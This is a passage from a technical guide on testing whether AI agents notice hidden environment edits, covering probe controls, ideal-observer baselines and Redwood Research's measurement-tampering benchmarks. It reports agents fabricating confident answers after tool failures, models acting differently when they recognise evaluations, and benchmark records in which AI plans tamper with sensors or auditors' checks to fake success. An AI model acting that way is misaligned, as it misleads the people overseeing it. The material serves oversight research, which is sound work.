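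*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with real files and databases. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when the system denied access. In one run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise finds that agents are far more honest when the tool's response clearly signals a failure. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt reduced dishonest answers about tenfold.

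Kaynar and colleagues also show why each edit needs checking. In 118 of their runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault fired, it changed nothing, sometimes because the result had only one row.

Agents may miss changes because they don't look for them. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explore an environment that later changes. They gave identical descriptions of it before and after the change in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%. In *BlindToChange* (2026), agents almost always found a real-world change when a question asked about it, but often missed the same change when a question merely depended on it. In tests like that of Warrier and colleagues, the instructions say in advance that the environment will change, so success shows that an agent can find a change but not that it would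 check for one unprompted.

### Telling three failures apart

An agent that still reports after an edit that the diamond is safe may have failed in any of three ways, and each needs a different test.

| Failure | In the text vault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence arrived | The agent never reads the scale after the edit | Repeat its tool calls on an unedited copy and compare the results |
| Evidence arrived and the agent ignored it | The scale reads "light" several times and the agent's belief does not move | Measure its belief just before and just after the readings |
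| The agent noticed the evidence but misexplained it | The agent blames the scale, although a test weight has just shown that it works | Set up the task so that each explanation leads to a different next action |

If every tool call gives the same result on both copies, the agent's only possible evidence is something it learned before the edit, so the experimenter should also search the earlier transcript. An agent that could have read the scale but didn't may still deserve criticism for poor checking rather than poor updating. The experimenter can insert the scale reading into a copy of the transcript to see what the agent would have done with it.

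By this standard, the identical descriptions in *AdaExploreBench* are ambiguous, because an agent may never have tried what changed. Some of Kraishan's missed faults are ambiguous too. His program changed numbers by 20% to 60%, and a fuel reading that drops from 40 litres to 25 may not look wrong, but a reading larger than the tank's capacity contradicts something the agent knows. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing only moments when the transcript contains enough evidence for a correct decision.

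Wang and colleagues' three measurements can show whether a belief changed when the evidence arrived. But asking whether the diamond is still there can't distinguish an agent that overlooked a low weight reading from one that attributed it to a broken scale, since both would answer yes. The experimenter should ask such questions in a copy of the transcript, because a question about the diamond could prompt the agent to check on it.

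Agents' written reactions are hard to sort reliably. Kraishan tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that noticed it and explained it away. A human and a model each applied these two labels and a third for no reaction. Their agreement was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.69 on the simpler question of whether the agent treated the result as a problem, so he based his results on that question.

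An agent's actions can show what it believes more clearly than its words. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe an agent that is reorganising files when a synchronisation program moves the folders. The agent receives "file not found" errors, treats them as a temporary glitch and keeps using the old folder structure. If it had understood the cause, it would have listed the folders again. In the vault, an agent that suspects the scale should test it with a known weight, and one that suspects theft should call the guard. Blaming the scale is a mistake only once theft is the more likely explanation under the ideal-observer baseline.

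An agent may also update its belief without acting on it. *STALE* (2026) tests assistants on 400 cases of outdated memories and finds that assistants that recognise a memory as outdated do not always use the new information. The experimenter should therefore record belief and behaviour separately.

### Signs that a change is artificial

An agent that notices a change may also suspect that somebody staged it. It might then ignore a missing diamond because it thinks the loss is part of a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) notes that leading models often recognise evaluations and may behave differently when they think someone is watching.

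Timestamps can easily reveal to an agent that its environment is simulated. In a simulated space habitat described in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents noticed that sensor times counted up from zero, and two readings within one watch had the same time. The crew had placeholder names, and one agent identified the simulation software from its sensor names and reporting style. The researchers switched to calendar dates, made every tool call advance the clock slightly and chose realistic names. In the 672 episodes they then analysed, no agent claimed to be in a simulation. They caution that this shows a change in what agents wrote, not that the agents believed the habitat was real.

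Contradictory records can also expose an edit, because a database may store the same fact in several places. If the experimenter changes the diamond's location but forgets to update the stored count of objects in the vault, the count no longer matches the location. STT-Arena's insulin example has similar flaws. The user asks for delivery before 8:00, although the deadline was originally 17:00. After the change, the clinic closes at noon according to its records but at 10:00 according to the simulated user.

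Environments simulated by a language model can produce contradictions even when nobody has edited their state. *EnvSimBench* (2026) describes a simulated task manager whose record showed a task in progress. When the agent tried to complete it, the model simulating the environment returned a message that the task was already complete. An agent's confusion after an edit could therefore have another cause. Ordinary code that reads and writes one shared record avoids this fault.

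Some contradictions are part of the test, such as a scale that disagrees with a frozen camera. They look natural if similar ones occur in ordinary use. For example, an outdated cache commonly returns old data with an old timestamp, but the same data with a fresh timestamp would be harder to explain.

A change with no visible cause is harder to repair. In a real company, a change to a clinic's hours usually leaves a notice, a user name and an entry in the change log, but a direct write to the database may leave none of these. The experimenter can create the usual records by making the change through the program that staff would use. These records give the agent more evidence, so the sham branch needs an equally ordinary log entry, such as one for saving the hours unchanged.

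*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a comparison in which simulated users asked more questions than real ones, were more polite and took turns unnaturally. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, so the experimenter should use the same simulated user in the edited and sham branches.

*Improving Evaluation Realism* describes several ways to make whole tests more convincing. One method scores each step of a test for realism and requests a revision if the score is too low. Others run the agent in the same software real users have or continue from records of real use. For a mid-task edit, the experimenter could start from a real work session and change one record partway through.

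Even in a realistic environment, a model may recognise a test from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates the effects of the task and the environment by running ordinary work tasks inside the test environment. If a model recognises those as tests, the environment is a cue. If it recognises only the high-stakes tasks, the task is the likelier cause. An experimenter can check edits in the same way, by showing a model transcripts with sham edits, natural changes and artificial changes, and asking which were staged. If the model picks out the artificial changes but not the natural ones, the edit needs improvement. If it suspects all three equally, the problem lies in the task or the environment.

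## Testing whether a probe reads the state or the observation

Asking an agent what it believes works only if it can answer, and its answer may not reflect what drives its actions. A probe works on any agent whose activations the experimenter can record, including a robot arm. But a probe trained on ordinary episodes may track whether the diamond is actually there or only whether it appears in the observation, and the experimenter needs cases where the two differ to find out which.

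### The conflict-case protocol

The test has five steps:

1. Train the probe on ordinary episodes, using the simulator's record of whether the diamond is really there.
2. Check it on other ordinary episodes, then fix its weights.
3. Make conflict cases of both kinds. In half of them, the diamond is gone and the camera still shows it. In the other half, the diamond is there and the camera shows an empty pedestal.
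4. Run the fixed probe on each edited branch and its sham branch.
5. Plot the probe's output against the time since the edit, next to the ideal observer's probability for the same episodes.

The test must include both cases where the diamond is gone but the picture shows it and cases where the diamond is present but the picture doesn't show it. If the diamond were gone in every case, a probe that always answered "present" would match the picture every time without reading it.

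Refitting the probe for each condition, instead of keeping its weights fixed, can give misleading scores, as an experiment by Jayabahu shows. He used 14 differently worded prompts to tell one language model to deceive rivals, and measured how well probes for the true bit worked in conversations with rivals. When he fitted a new probe for each prompt, the scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had made the model hide the truth. A single probe, fitted once on a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on conversations with allies. The model and the conversations were the same, so the difference came from the probes.

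A probe that reads the truth as well as the evidence allows should follow the ideal observer's curve. With the earlier numbers for the vault and a camera fault chance of 0.001, the observer gives "gone" a probability of 6% after three light readings and 96% after five. With the scale alone, it would reach 78% after two.

If a probe reads only the picture, its output stays flat. If the output stays low for three readings and then climbs steeply, the agent has probably combined the two sensors. A climb after the first or second reading suggests that the probe reads the scale, which is also an observation. A rise before any light reading suggests a leak. Real readings vary, so the experimenter should compute the ideal curve for each episode and average that curve and the probe's over the same episodes. A probe's probabilities may be badly calibrated in unfamiliar situations, so the timing of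 the rise is more informative than its exact height.

Probes can find the truth even when a model's output contradicts it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually still found the correct answer in the activations, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training data. In the vault, however, the agent's input is wrong, so the agent has to work out the truth from other evidence before a probe can find it.

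### Scoring 200 conflict cases

Suppose the experimenter runs 200 conflict cases, 100 of each kind, and records one prediction from the probe in each. The variable is binary, so every prediction matches either the true state or the observation. If 46 predictions match the state and 154 match the observation, the probe matches the state in 46/200 = 23% of cases.

The Wilson formula gives a confidence interval for a share p out of n cases:

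(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The probe matched the state in 23% of 200 cases, with a 95% interval (z = 1.96) of 18% to 29%. Random guessing would match the state about half the time, so this probe clearly favours the observation.

The formula assumes independent cases. If the 200 cases are four branches from each of 50 saves, and branches from the same save nearly always give the same result, they carry about as much information as 50 cases. The interval then widens to between 14% and 36%.

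Whether 23% is a bad result depends on the evidence the agent received. Suppose an ideal observer, choosing the more probable value each time, would match the state in 190 of the 200 cases (95%). Then in at least 144 cases, the evidence favored the true value but the probe gave a wrong answer. Either the agent did not use the evidence, or the probe reads something other than the agent's conclusion, most likely the picture.

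Suppose the ideal observer would match the state in only 20% of the cases, perhaps because the scale was switched off in four episodes out of five. Without the scale's readings, believing the camera was the right inference, so the probe's 23% is not a shortfall. But it doesn't prove that the probe follows the evidence. The probe and the ideal observer agree in 194 of the 200 cases if the probe matches the state in the same 40 cases as the ideal observer and in six others, but in only 114 if its 46 matches are all in different cases. A probe that always repeated the picture would agree with the ideal observer in 160 cases, so the experimenter should compare the two case by case and look for agreement well above 160.

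*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same standard for a network's memory. Choosing the most probable state under the exact belief gives the lowest possible error rate, so the paper compares the error rates of its memory designs with that minimum instead of with zero.

### Controls for leaks and for the probe itself

One control is to train a classifier on the raw observations alone to predict whether the diamond is there. If every sensor is frozen, the classifier should do no better than chance at telling edited branches from sham ones. If the scale is live, it can legitimately beat chance, but it should not beat the ideal observer by more than random variation would explain.

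Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this control on a simulated robot arm in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*. The arm saw a cue showing which side of an object to grasp and which slot to put it in, then had to wait. A classifier given short stretches of raw observations from the wait identified the side correctly 53% of the time and the slot 51%, where chance is 50%. The observations therefore showed no sign of containing the answer, so the arm had to remember it.

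Real leaks also occurred. In one version of a task, contact artefacts smaller than a millimetre made an object's hidden mass decodable 79% to 93% of the time. Adding 2 mm of sensor noise and attaching the object to the hand without simulated contact removed the leak.

Li, Xu and colleagues then planted a leak to see whether ordinary results would reveal it. They shifted the reported height of the held object by 8 mm, up or down depending on the correct slot. The robot's success rate rose from 59% to 96%. They had expected that policies exploiting the leak would store less in memory, but a warning rule based on that expectation flagged only one of 96 runs. A leak can make an agent look more capable without obviously changing what it stores in memory, which is a good reason to test the observations directly.

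An agent can also store information in the world. One policy moved its hand to slightly different positions depending on the slot, and the gap between these positions grew from 0.04 to 2.07 cm while it carried the object. A classifier on the observations would detect this difference even if the simulator had no fault. To distinguish the agent's behavior from a simulator fault, the experimenter can replay one fixed sequence of actions in both branches. Any remaining difference in the observations cannot come from the agent's choices.

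A probe with enough adjustable weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with what the network computes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which only the probe itself can learn. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes with similar accuracy.

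For edits, the label shuffling has to account for timing. If every theft in the training data happens after step 100, a probe can score well just by reading how far the episode has run. To control for this, an experimenter can shuffle training labels only among steps at the same point in the episode, and labels in edited episodes only among steps at the same time since the edit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so the paper shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by 0.284 in AUROC on average for one model and 0.263 for another, so they read more than position.

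A probe for a quantity such as the diamond's position needs a slightly different control, because it is scored by the size of its error rather than by its accuracy. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains a control probe on shuffled values of each physical variable and measures its error on the true values. This gives the error to expect from a probe that has learned nothing useful.

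The experimenter should also try probes of different capacity, such as a linear probe and a small neural network. If only the neural network succeeds, the activations may hold the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Or they may hold the last ten scale readings, and the probe may have learned to do the Bayesian update itself. Training the same network directly on those ten readings shows how well it can infer the answer without the agent's activations.

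Sham edits are the last control. The probe's output should be the same in the sham and untouched branches. If every sensor is frozen, it should also be the same in the edited branch.

### The recovery score and the hidden-automaton study

Raw accuracy is misleading when one value is much more common than the other. If the diamond is present in 95% of time steps, a probe that always answers "present" is 95% accurate. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this with a recovery score:

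recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

Here acc is the probe's accuracy on new data and maj is the accuracy of always predicting the most common value. A probe with 96% accuracy on those steps scores only (0.96 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.2. In the 200 conflict cases, where both values are equally common, the probe scores (0.23 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.54. The score is negative because the probe usually outputs the observed value instead of the true one.

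Allchin wanted to know whether agents that earn reward learn the hidden state of their task. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that updates its state after each symbol it receives. At each step, the agent has a one-half chance of choosing the symbol; otherwise, the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the simplest task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

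Because the automaton is known, he could compute the best possible success rate and express the agent's reward as a fraction of it. He also trained a network of the same design directly on the true states to check that it could represent them. He calls a failure a perception gap when such a network can represent the state but the agent's average recovery score is below 0.5, and a planning gap when the probe recovers the state but the agent earns too little reward.

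He tested 153 randomly generated automata, with five training runs for each. Of these, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. The effect of earlier states therefore never disappears, and the agent has to keep a running count. The agents had a perception gap on 86 of the 103, or 83%, with a Wilson interval from 75% to 89%. They also had one on 20 of the other 50, where the effect of earlier states can disappear, so it is not safe to assume that an agent has learned the state on either kind of automaton.

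The results barely changed when he replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, and 103 of the 106 gaps remained. An agent that keeps returning to a few states makes them easier to predict, so testing a probe only on the agent's usual episodes may overstate how good it is. He therefore also tested the agents' networks on episodes of random play, where 102 of the gaps remained and ten new ones appeared.

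Agents rarely did well without learning the state. In the 106 cases with a perception gap, the median reward was 48% of the best possible, and only two reached 85%. But low reward did not show which kind of failure had occurred. On one task with a planning gap, the probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points above the majority rate, yet the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward.

He also tested whether agents used the states the probe could read. On another planning task, he changed the activations along the direction the probe had found and checked whether the agent switched to the action that fitted the new state. Across five training runs, it did so in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for a change of equal size in a random direction. In two runs, the probe's direction worked no better than a random one, so a state the probe can read may have little influence on what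 an agent does.

For a pretrained language model, the experimenter should also compare the probe's score after training with its score on the same model before training. On a task with seven states, a probe on a small Qwen model scored 0.87 before any training on the task, where guessing gives 0.14. A high score after training is therefore weak evidence of what the training taught.

In all of these tasks, the symbols determine the state completely, so an ideal observer would score 100%. In the vault, the evidence is often incomplete, so it is fairer to replace the 1 in the recovery score with the ideal observer's accuracy. An example in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* shows why the observation also needs its own baseline. The hidden state is a whole number from 1 to 50. Late in an episode, choosing the most probable number under the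 exact belief is right 88% of the time, while repeating the previous observation is right 26% of the time and guessing is right 2% of the time. Repeating the observation therefore recovers (0.26 − 0.02)/(0.88 − 0.02) = 28% of the achievable improvement over guessing, without any inference. The adjusted score only makes sense when the ideal observer does clearly better than the majority rate.

### The Intervention Gap and its three gates

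Some agents plan with a learned world model, and for these the experimenter needs to know more than whether a probe can read the present state. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests whether such a model also predicts correctly how actions will change that state. The main task is Cheetah, in which a simulated animal runs, and the variable is the speed of its torso. The test has three gates:

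1. Capture. A linear readout must recover the variable from the model's encodings of real situations that were not in the readout's training data.
2. Real-effect resolvability. The simulator runs different actions from the same starting point. The readout must detect the differences they make when it reads the model's encodings of the real outcomes.
3. Propagation. The model imagines the outcomes of the same actions without seeing them. The readout's answers for these imagined outcomes should match the real effects.

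Vakalis interprets the third gate only if the model passes the first two, because otherwise a bad result could be caused by the readout. Scores are R² values, where 1 is perfect. For effects, a score below 0 means the predictions are worse than predicting that the actions make no difference.

| Task and model | Current state | Real effects | Imagined effects | Clearly below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
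| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 | 1 of 3 |

LeWorldModel is the model Maes and colleagues tested with teleports and colour changes. On Cheetah, the readout recovered the current speed fairly well, but the imagined effects of actions only five steps ahead had a squared error about four to seven times that of predicting no effect. The models' encodings did change in response to the actions, and as a whole they changed in roughly the right direction, but the part of the change that carried torso speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

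The failure was not always this extreme. PreJEPA's imagined effects were close to zero, and on Finger Spin, where a robot finger spins an object, only one of three training runs scored below zero. But in all 11 models, the readout did worse on imagined outcomes than on real ones. The second-gate scores for LeWorldModel on Cheetah are low, so the readout detected only a small part of the real effects there. This makes the exact size of the failure less certain, though the readout still did far better on real outcomes than on imagined ones.

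Good reward predictions did not rule out such errors. Vakalis used a coarser measure to compare five sizes of TD-MPC2, another world model. The models with larger errors about action effects earned less reward (a rank correlation of −0.90), but all five had small and nearly equal errors in predicting reward. The largest model was nearly the best at predicting reward and the worst at predicting action effects. The comparison covers only five related models on one task. On the same measure, LeWorldModel's error was less than half that of a TD-MPC2 model, even though it failed severely at the third gate, so the two measures evidently capture different things.

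The result also depended on where in the model the readout was taken. DreamerV3, another world model, represents its current situation as a set of probabilities and then draws a sample from them. In all four trained versions that Vakalis tested, a readout on the scores used to compute these probabilities passed the first gate, but readouts on the sample and on the model's recurrent memory never did. An experimenter who had probed only the memory might have concluded that the information was missing.

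The study varies actions rather than editing the state. Every change follows from the normal dynamics, and every sensor reading matches the true state. Its numbers therefore do not measure how a world model responds to a hidden edit, but the order of the gates still applies. The probe should first read the variable in ordinary episodes, then respond correctly to a visible edit made with every sensor working. Its response to a hidden edit is worth interpreting only after it passes both tests.

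A probe can have a high R² and still fail the second gate. Suppose the diamond can lie anywhere along a 2-metre shelf, and a probe typically misjudges its position by 5 cm. The probe's R² is above 0.99, but it cannot reliably detect a 3 cm move. Several TD-MPC2 models failed in this way. A readout recovered their current state but could not distinguish the effects of different actions.

The method for computing uncertainty also carries over. Each of the 96 test families on Cheetah contains three starting points and six comparisons between actions. Vakalis resamples whole families to get confidence intervals, and an experimenter can likewise resample whole saves, with all their branches. If the agent has a world model, the experimenter can also add a true third gate and check whether the model's imagined futures start from the edited state or the old one.

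### Why a failed probe does not prove ignorance

An agent may respond correctly to an edit without storing the edited variable, because it needs to keep only what its actions depend on. Suppose the agent should call the guard whether the diamond has been stolen or the scale is broken. After a run of light readings, its memory could hold only an instruction to call the guard. A probe for the diamond would then do badly because the memory does not separate the two causes, even though the agent responded to the evidence.

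Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, give a mathematical version of this idea. In control theory, the co-state measures how much the lowest achievable future cost V would change if each part of the state x changed slightly:

λ = ∇ₓV(x)

For a broad class of systems, the co-state contains what the controller needs to know about the hidden part of the state to choose the best action. Leeftink and colleagues argue that a recurrent policy's memory can therefore hold the co-state instead of the full belief state. With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the memory can be h = P x̂, where x̂ is the estimated state and P is a matrix that converts it into effects on future cost. If a variable has no effect on future cost, its column in P is zero, so the memory does not depend on its estimated value.

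Their experiments are weaker evidence that this happens in practice. They trained policies to bring an oscillating system to rest while seeing only part of its state. A linear model could predict the co-state from the true state with an R² of 0.87, so a memory that merely tracked the state should score about as well. Of six types of network trained on reward alone, only one clearly beat this level. A linear readout could also recover the true state, with an R² between 0.81 and 0.96, so the policies mostly kept the parts of the state they could have discarded. Adding a training target based on the co-state made the co-state more readable in every type of network, but in most of them it also made the true state more readable.

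Li, Xu and colleagues produced a policy that discarded a variable. Their robot learned one of up to 512 hidden masses early in each episode. The mass affected how the arm moved but never which action the expert chose. Identifying one of 512 masses takes nine bits, but the robot's memory held at most 0.04 bits of information about the mass during grasping. The robot still succeeded in 91% to 99% of trials. Its memory could take only 16 values, and the training penalised storing extra information, so an ordinary network might keep more. The Rubik's Cube policy, whose memory revealed little about the cube's mass, may be a natural example of a policy discarding a variable.

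What an agent needs to remember also changes during an episode. In the task with two cues, the robot needs to remember two bits before the grasp (the side and the slot), only the slot until it places the object, and neither afterwards. If a probe for the grasp side fails after the grasp, that is not evidence that the robot missed the cue.

A failed probe is therefore more informative if the edited variable affects a later choice and the experimenter runs the probe just before that choice. Training a second probe to predict the best action, given what the agent has observed, also helps. If this probe succeeds and the probe for the diamond fails, the agent has probably kept a summary of the evidence. If both probes fail across several layers and probe capacities, and the agent also acts as if nothing had happened, it most likely has not registered the change.

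### Probes that learn to detect edits

Adding conflict cases to an ambiguous probe's training data can remove the ambiguity, but it can also turn the probe into a detector of edits. What a probe measures depends heavily on its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. It also points out that some probes that their developers present as deception detectors were in effect trained on examples of lying.

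Suppose the edits leave a faint trace in the activations, perhaps from a small rendering difference. The table lists the four possible combinations.

| Picture | Trace of an edit | True state |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | No | Present |
| Empty | No | Gone |
| Diamond | Yes | Gone |
| Empty | Yes | Present |

If the experimenter adds only hidden removals, the training data contain the first three rows. A linear probe can fit them perfectly by giving the picture a positive weight and the trace a negative one. It outputs "present" when the picture shows a diamond and there is no trace, without using any information about the diamond itself.

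Adding the fourth row blocks this shortcut, because no weighted sum of the picture and the trace fits all four rows. Jayabahu makes the same argument about his probes trained on both allies and rivals. However, a nonlinear probe can still combine the two signals, and so can a linear one if the agent's network has already combined them. Sham edits with a frozen camera also help, because they add cases where the trace is present but the picture is right, so the trace no longer reveals a conflict. They do not help with a trace that only real edits leave.

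Experimenters can test for this problem with tampering that arises inside the simulation. For example, the robber may hold a photograph in front of the lens before taking the diamond, or the camera may break down by itself during a theft. The experimenter doesn't edit the simulator's memory in these episodes, but the simulator still records where the diamond is. A probe that reads the diamond's actual location should do about as well in these episodes as in edited ones, provided the agent gets equally good evidence in both.

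Suppose a probe trained on edited episodes matches the state in 96% of new edited cases but in only 6 of 20 cases of natural tampering. The ideal observer would match the state in about 95% of both. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 20 runs from 15% to 52%, so even this small sample shows that the probe relies heavily on something specific to edits.

Natural tampering leaves signs of its own, such as the robber's hand near the lens, and a probe could pass by detecting those. The experimenter therefore needs matching episodes in which the robber holds up the photograph but leaves without the diamond. Leaving one kind of tampering out of the probe's training also helps. For example, a probe trained on photographs and broken cameras can be tested on a looped video.

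## What tests with tampered measurements have found

Twenty cases of natural tampering can show that a probe detects only edits, but developing a better probe takes thousands of cases. The main early attempt to produce them was *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper turned the vault problem into four datasets of text records. In some records, the attempt failed but all the measurements indicate success, because something in the text interferes with them.

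### Four sets of records

Each record has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the true answer. The untrusted set is more varied and includes records whose measurements are all positive although the true answer is no, which the researchers call fake positives. In a real positive, the true answer is also yes. The split imitates a plausible course of AI training. While a system imitates human demonstrations, people can follow what it does and rule out tampering, but they may lose track once it learns from rewards.

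A detector is trained on the texts, the measurements and which set each record belongs to, without the true answers for the untrusted set. It must then score real positives higher than fake ones, and AUROC measures how well it does so. A detector that only reproduces the measurements gets 0.5, because the measurements are all positive in both groups.

| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True answer | Trusted set |
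|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Python code that acts on a vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description | Whether the diamond is still there | Only simple actions |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to earn a set profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Whether the account really holds the money | Stories in very simple English |
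| Text properties | A passage with conditional instructions for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten passage has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Whether the passage meets the last condition | A limited group of conditions |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, test cases and a program | Whether the program passes each test | Whether the program is correct | Programs of at most four lines |

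GPT-4 wrote the stories and also judged what the auditor would find and whether the money was there, so the "true" answers are a model's opinions. The diamond answers are exact. Here is how one fake positive from that set works:

| Stage | What the code does | Contents of the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Creates the vault | Diamond |
| Protector | Makes the shine check always return 5, makes the printed description always mention a diamond, and inserts a rock as hard as a diamond | Rock, diamond |
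| Robber | Takes the last item | Rock |
| Measurements | Shine is 5, hardness is 5 and the description mentions a diamond | Rock |

In a similar record, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes the glass. The measurements are again all positive, but this time the diamond is still there.

The researchers generated such code from 29 easy and 76 hard templates. Trusted records use only the easy templates, which never produce a fake positive. The training data contain 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted records. Of the untrusted records, 10% are fake positives, 40% are real positives, 35% have only negative measurements, and 15% have both positive and negative measurements.

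The test records leave out cases where the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. These cases would help distinguish a diamond detector, which should score them high, from a tampering detector, which should score them low. Roger and colleagues excluded them because either detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper. But without them, and without cases where the diamond is present but the measurements indicate that it is absent, a high AUROC can't show that a probe tracks whether the diamond is present.

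### From predicting measurements to detecting tampering

The techniques build on language models fine-tuned to predict the measurements from the text. The models ranged from 350 million parameters for the diamonds to 7 billion for text properties. Like the SmartVault's predictor, such a model may have to infer what really happened, and a probe could then read this from its embeddings.

Three simple methods serve as baselines. The first trains a whole model on the trusted set to predict whether all measurements are positive, in the hope that its predictions will also match the truth outside that set. The second freezes the measurement predictor and trains only a new probe on the same data and task. The third uses the predictor's own confidence that all measurements will be positive, which may be higher when no tampering complicates the prediction.

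The most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on failed attempts. If a robber fools two sensors but not the third, the measurements disagree, and the researchers know that something is wrong without knowing the true answer. The technique has four steps:

1. Train the model to predict the measurements in both sets.
2. Freeze it and collect its embeddings for the trusted records and for the untrusted records whose measurements disagree.
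3. Train a linear probe to tell these two groups apart, leaving out all other records.
4. Apply the probe to untrusted records whose measurements are all positive, and treat those that resemble the inconsistent group as fake.

For the diamonds, step 3 uses 5,000 trusted records and 3,000 inconsistent ones. None of them are fake positives, so the technique works only if successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model.

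Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, which include both real and fake positives. It relies on the fake positives differing more from the trusted ones than the real untrusted positives do.

Probing after concept erasure first removes the information about whether all measurements are positive. The researchers average the embeddings of untrusted records with all-positive measurements, subtract the average for the other untrusted records, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction n. They then replace each embedding z with

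π(z) = z − ⟨z, n⟩n

where ⟨z, n⟩ is the component of z along n. Suppose the two averages are (4, 1) and (0, 1). Then n is (1, 0), and an embedding of (3, 5) becomes (0, 5). Both averages become (0, 1), so they no longer differ. A probe trained on the trusted set must then find some other sign that the diamond is there, which may be the diamond itself.

In exclusion fine-tuning, the model is still trained to predict individual measurements on every record, but its prediction of whether they are all positive is not trained on untrusted positives. This is meant to make that prediction depend on the diamond rather than on signs of successful tampering. The technique reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the diamonds, but a version without the training on individual measurements reached 0.90. Roger and colleagues concluded that their explanation probably did not account for the good result.

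### The scores and the remaining gap

For comparison, the researchers trained a probe on the true answers. It estimates how much a detector could achieve with the same embeddings.

| Dataset | Best technique without true answers | Compared with a probe trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Probing for evidence of tampering, 0.93 to 0.95 | Accounts of the gap conflict |
| Generated stories | Probing for evidence of tampering, 0.86 | Clearly worse; the comparison probe is nearly perfect |
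| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering | Clearly worse |
| Function correctness | The simple methods | Much worse |

On the diamonds, Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique comes close to the comparison probe and in another that four techniques nearly match it. These statements may conflict partly because they use different standards for "close". A detector that scores 0.95 is within 0.05 of the maximum but still ranks one pair in twenty wrongly.

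The diamond results held up in two checks. The detectors performed similarly on actions left out of the training data, so they were not merely recognising familiar tricks, though the same people had written the new ones. The researchers could also choose a cut-off without knowing the true answers, by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores. They aimed to let 5% of fake positives through, and the evidence-of-tampering probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%.

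In a third check, replacing Python keywords and common words with random letters barely changed the scores. The researchers took this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns that do not depend on knowing Python. This result is harder to interpret, because such patterns might come from tracking the vault's contents or from regularities in how the templates produce records.

Results were worse on the stories, where probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked fake positives above real ones. In a special version of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, the evidence-of-tampering probe failed because it could learn whether the auditor would notice something instead of whether anything had happened. This is a form of the human simulator's mistake. Training a whole new model on the same task sometimes raised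 the score to between 0.90 and 0.95, perhaps because training on measurements had already taught the original predictor to attend to what the auditor would find.

The best technique relies on disagreement between measurements as evidence of tampering. This evidence is weak in function correctness, where a program that passes two tests and fails a third usually has an ordinary bug. Measurements can also disagree by chance in text properties.

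### Later results

A commenter on *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers' summary of their benchmark paper, was disappointed that the paper had only two citations and questioned whether people can build enough robust, redundant measurements for the most important tasks. The researchers restrict the approach to concrete, short-term outcomes, such as whether a power plant really generates electricity.

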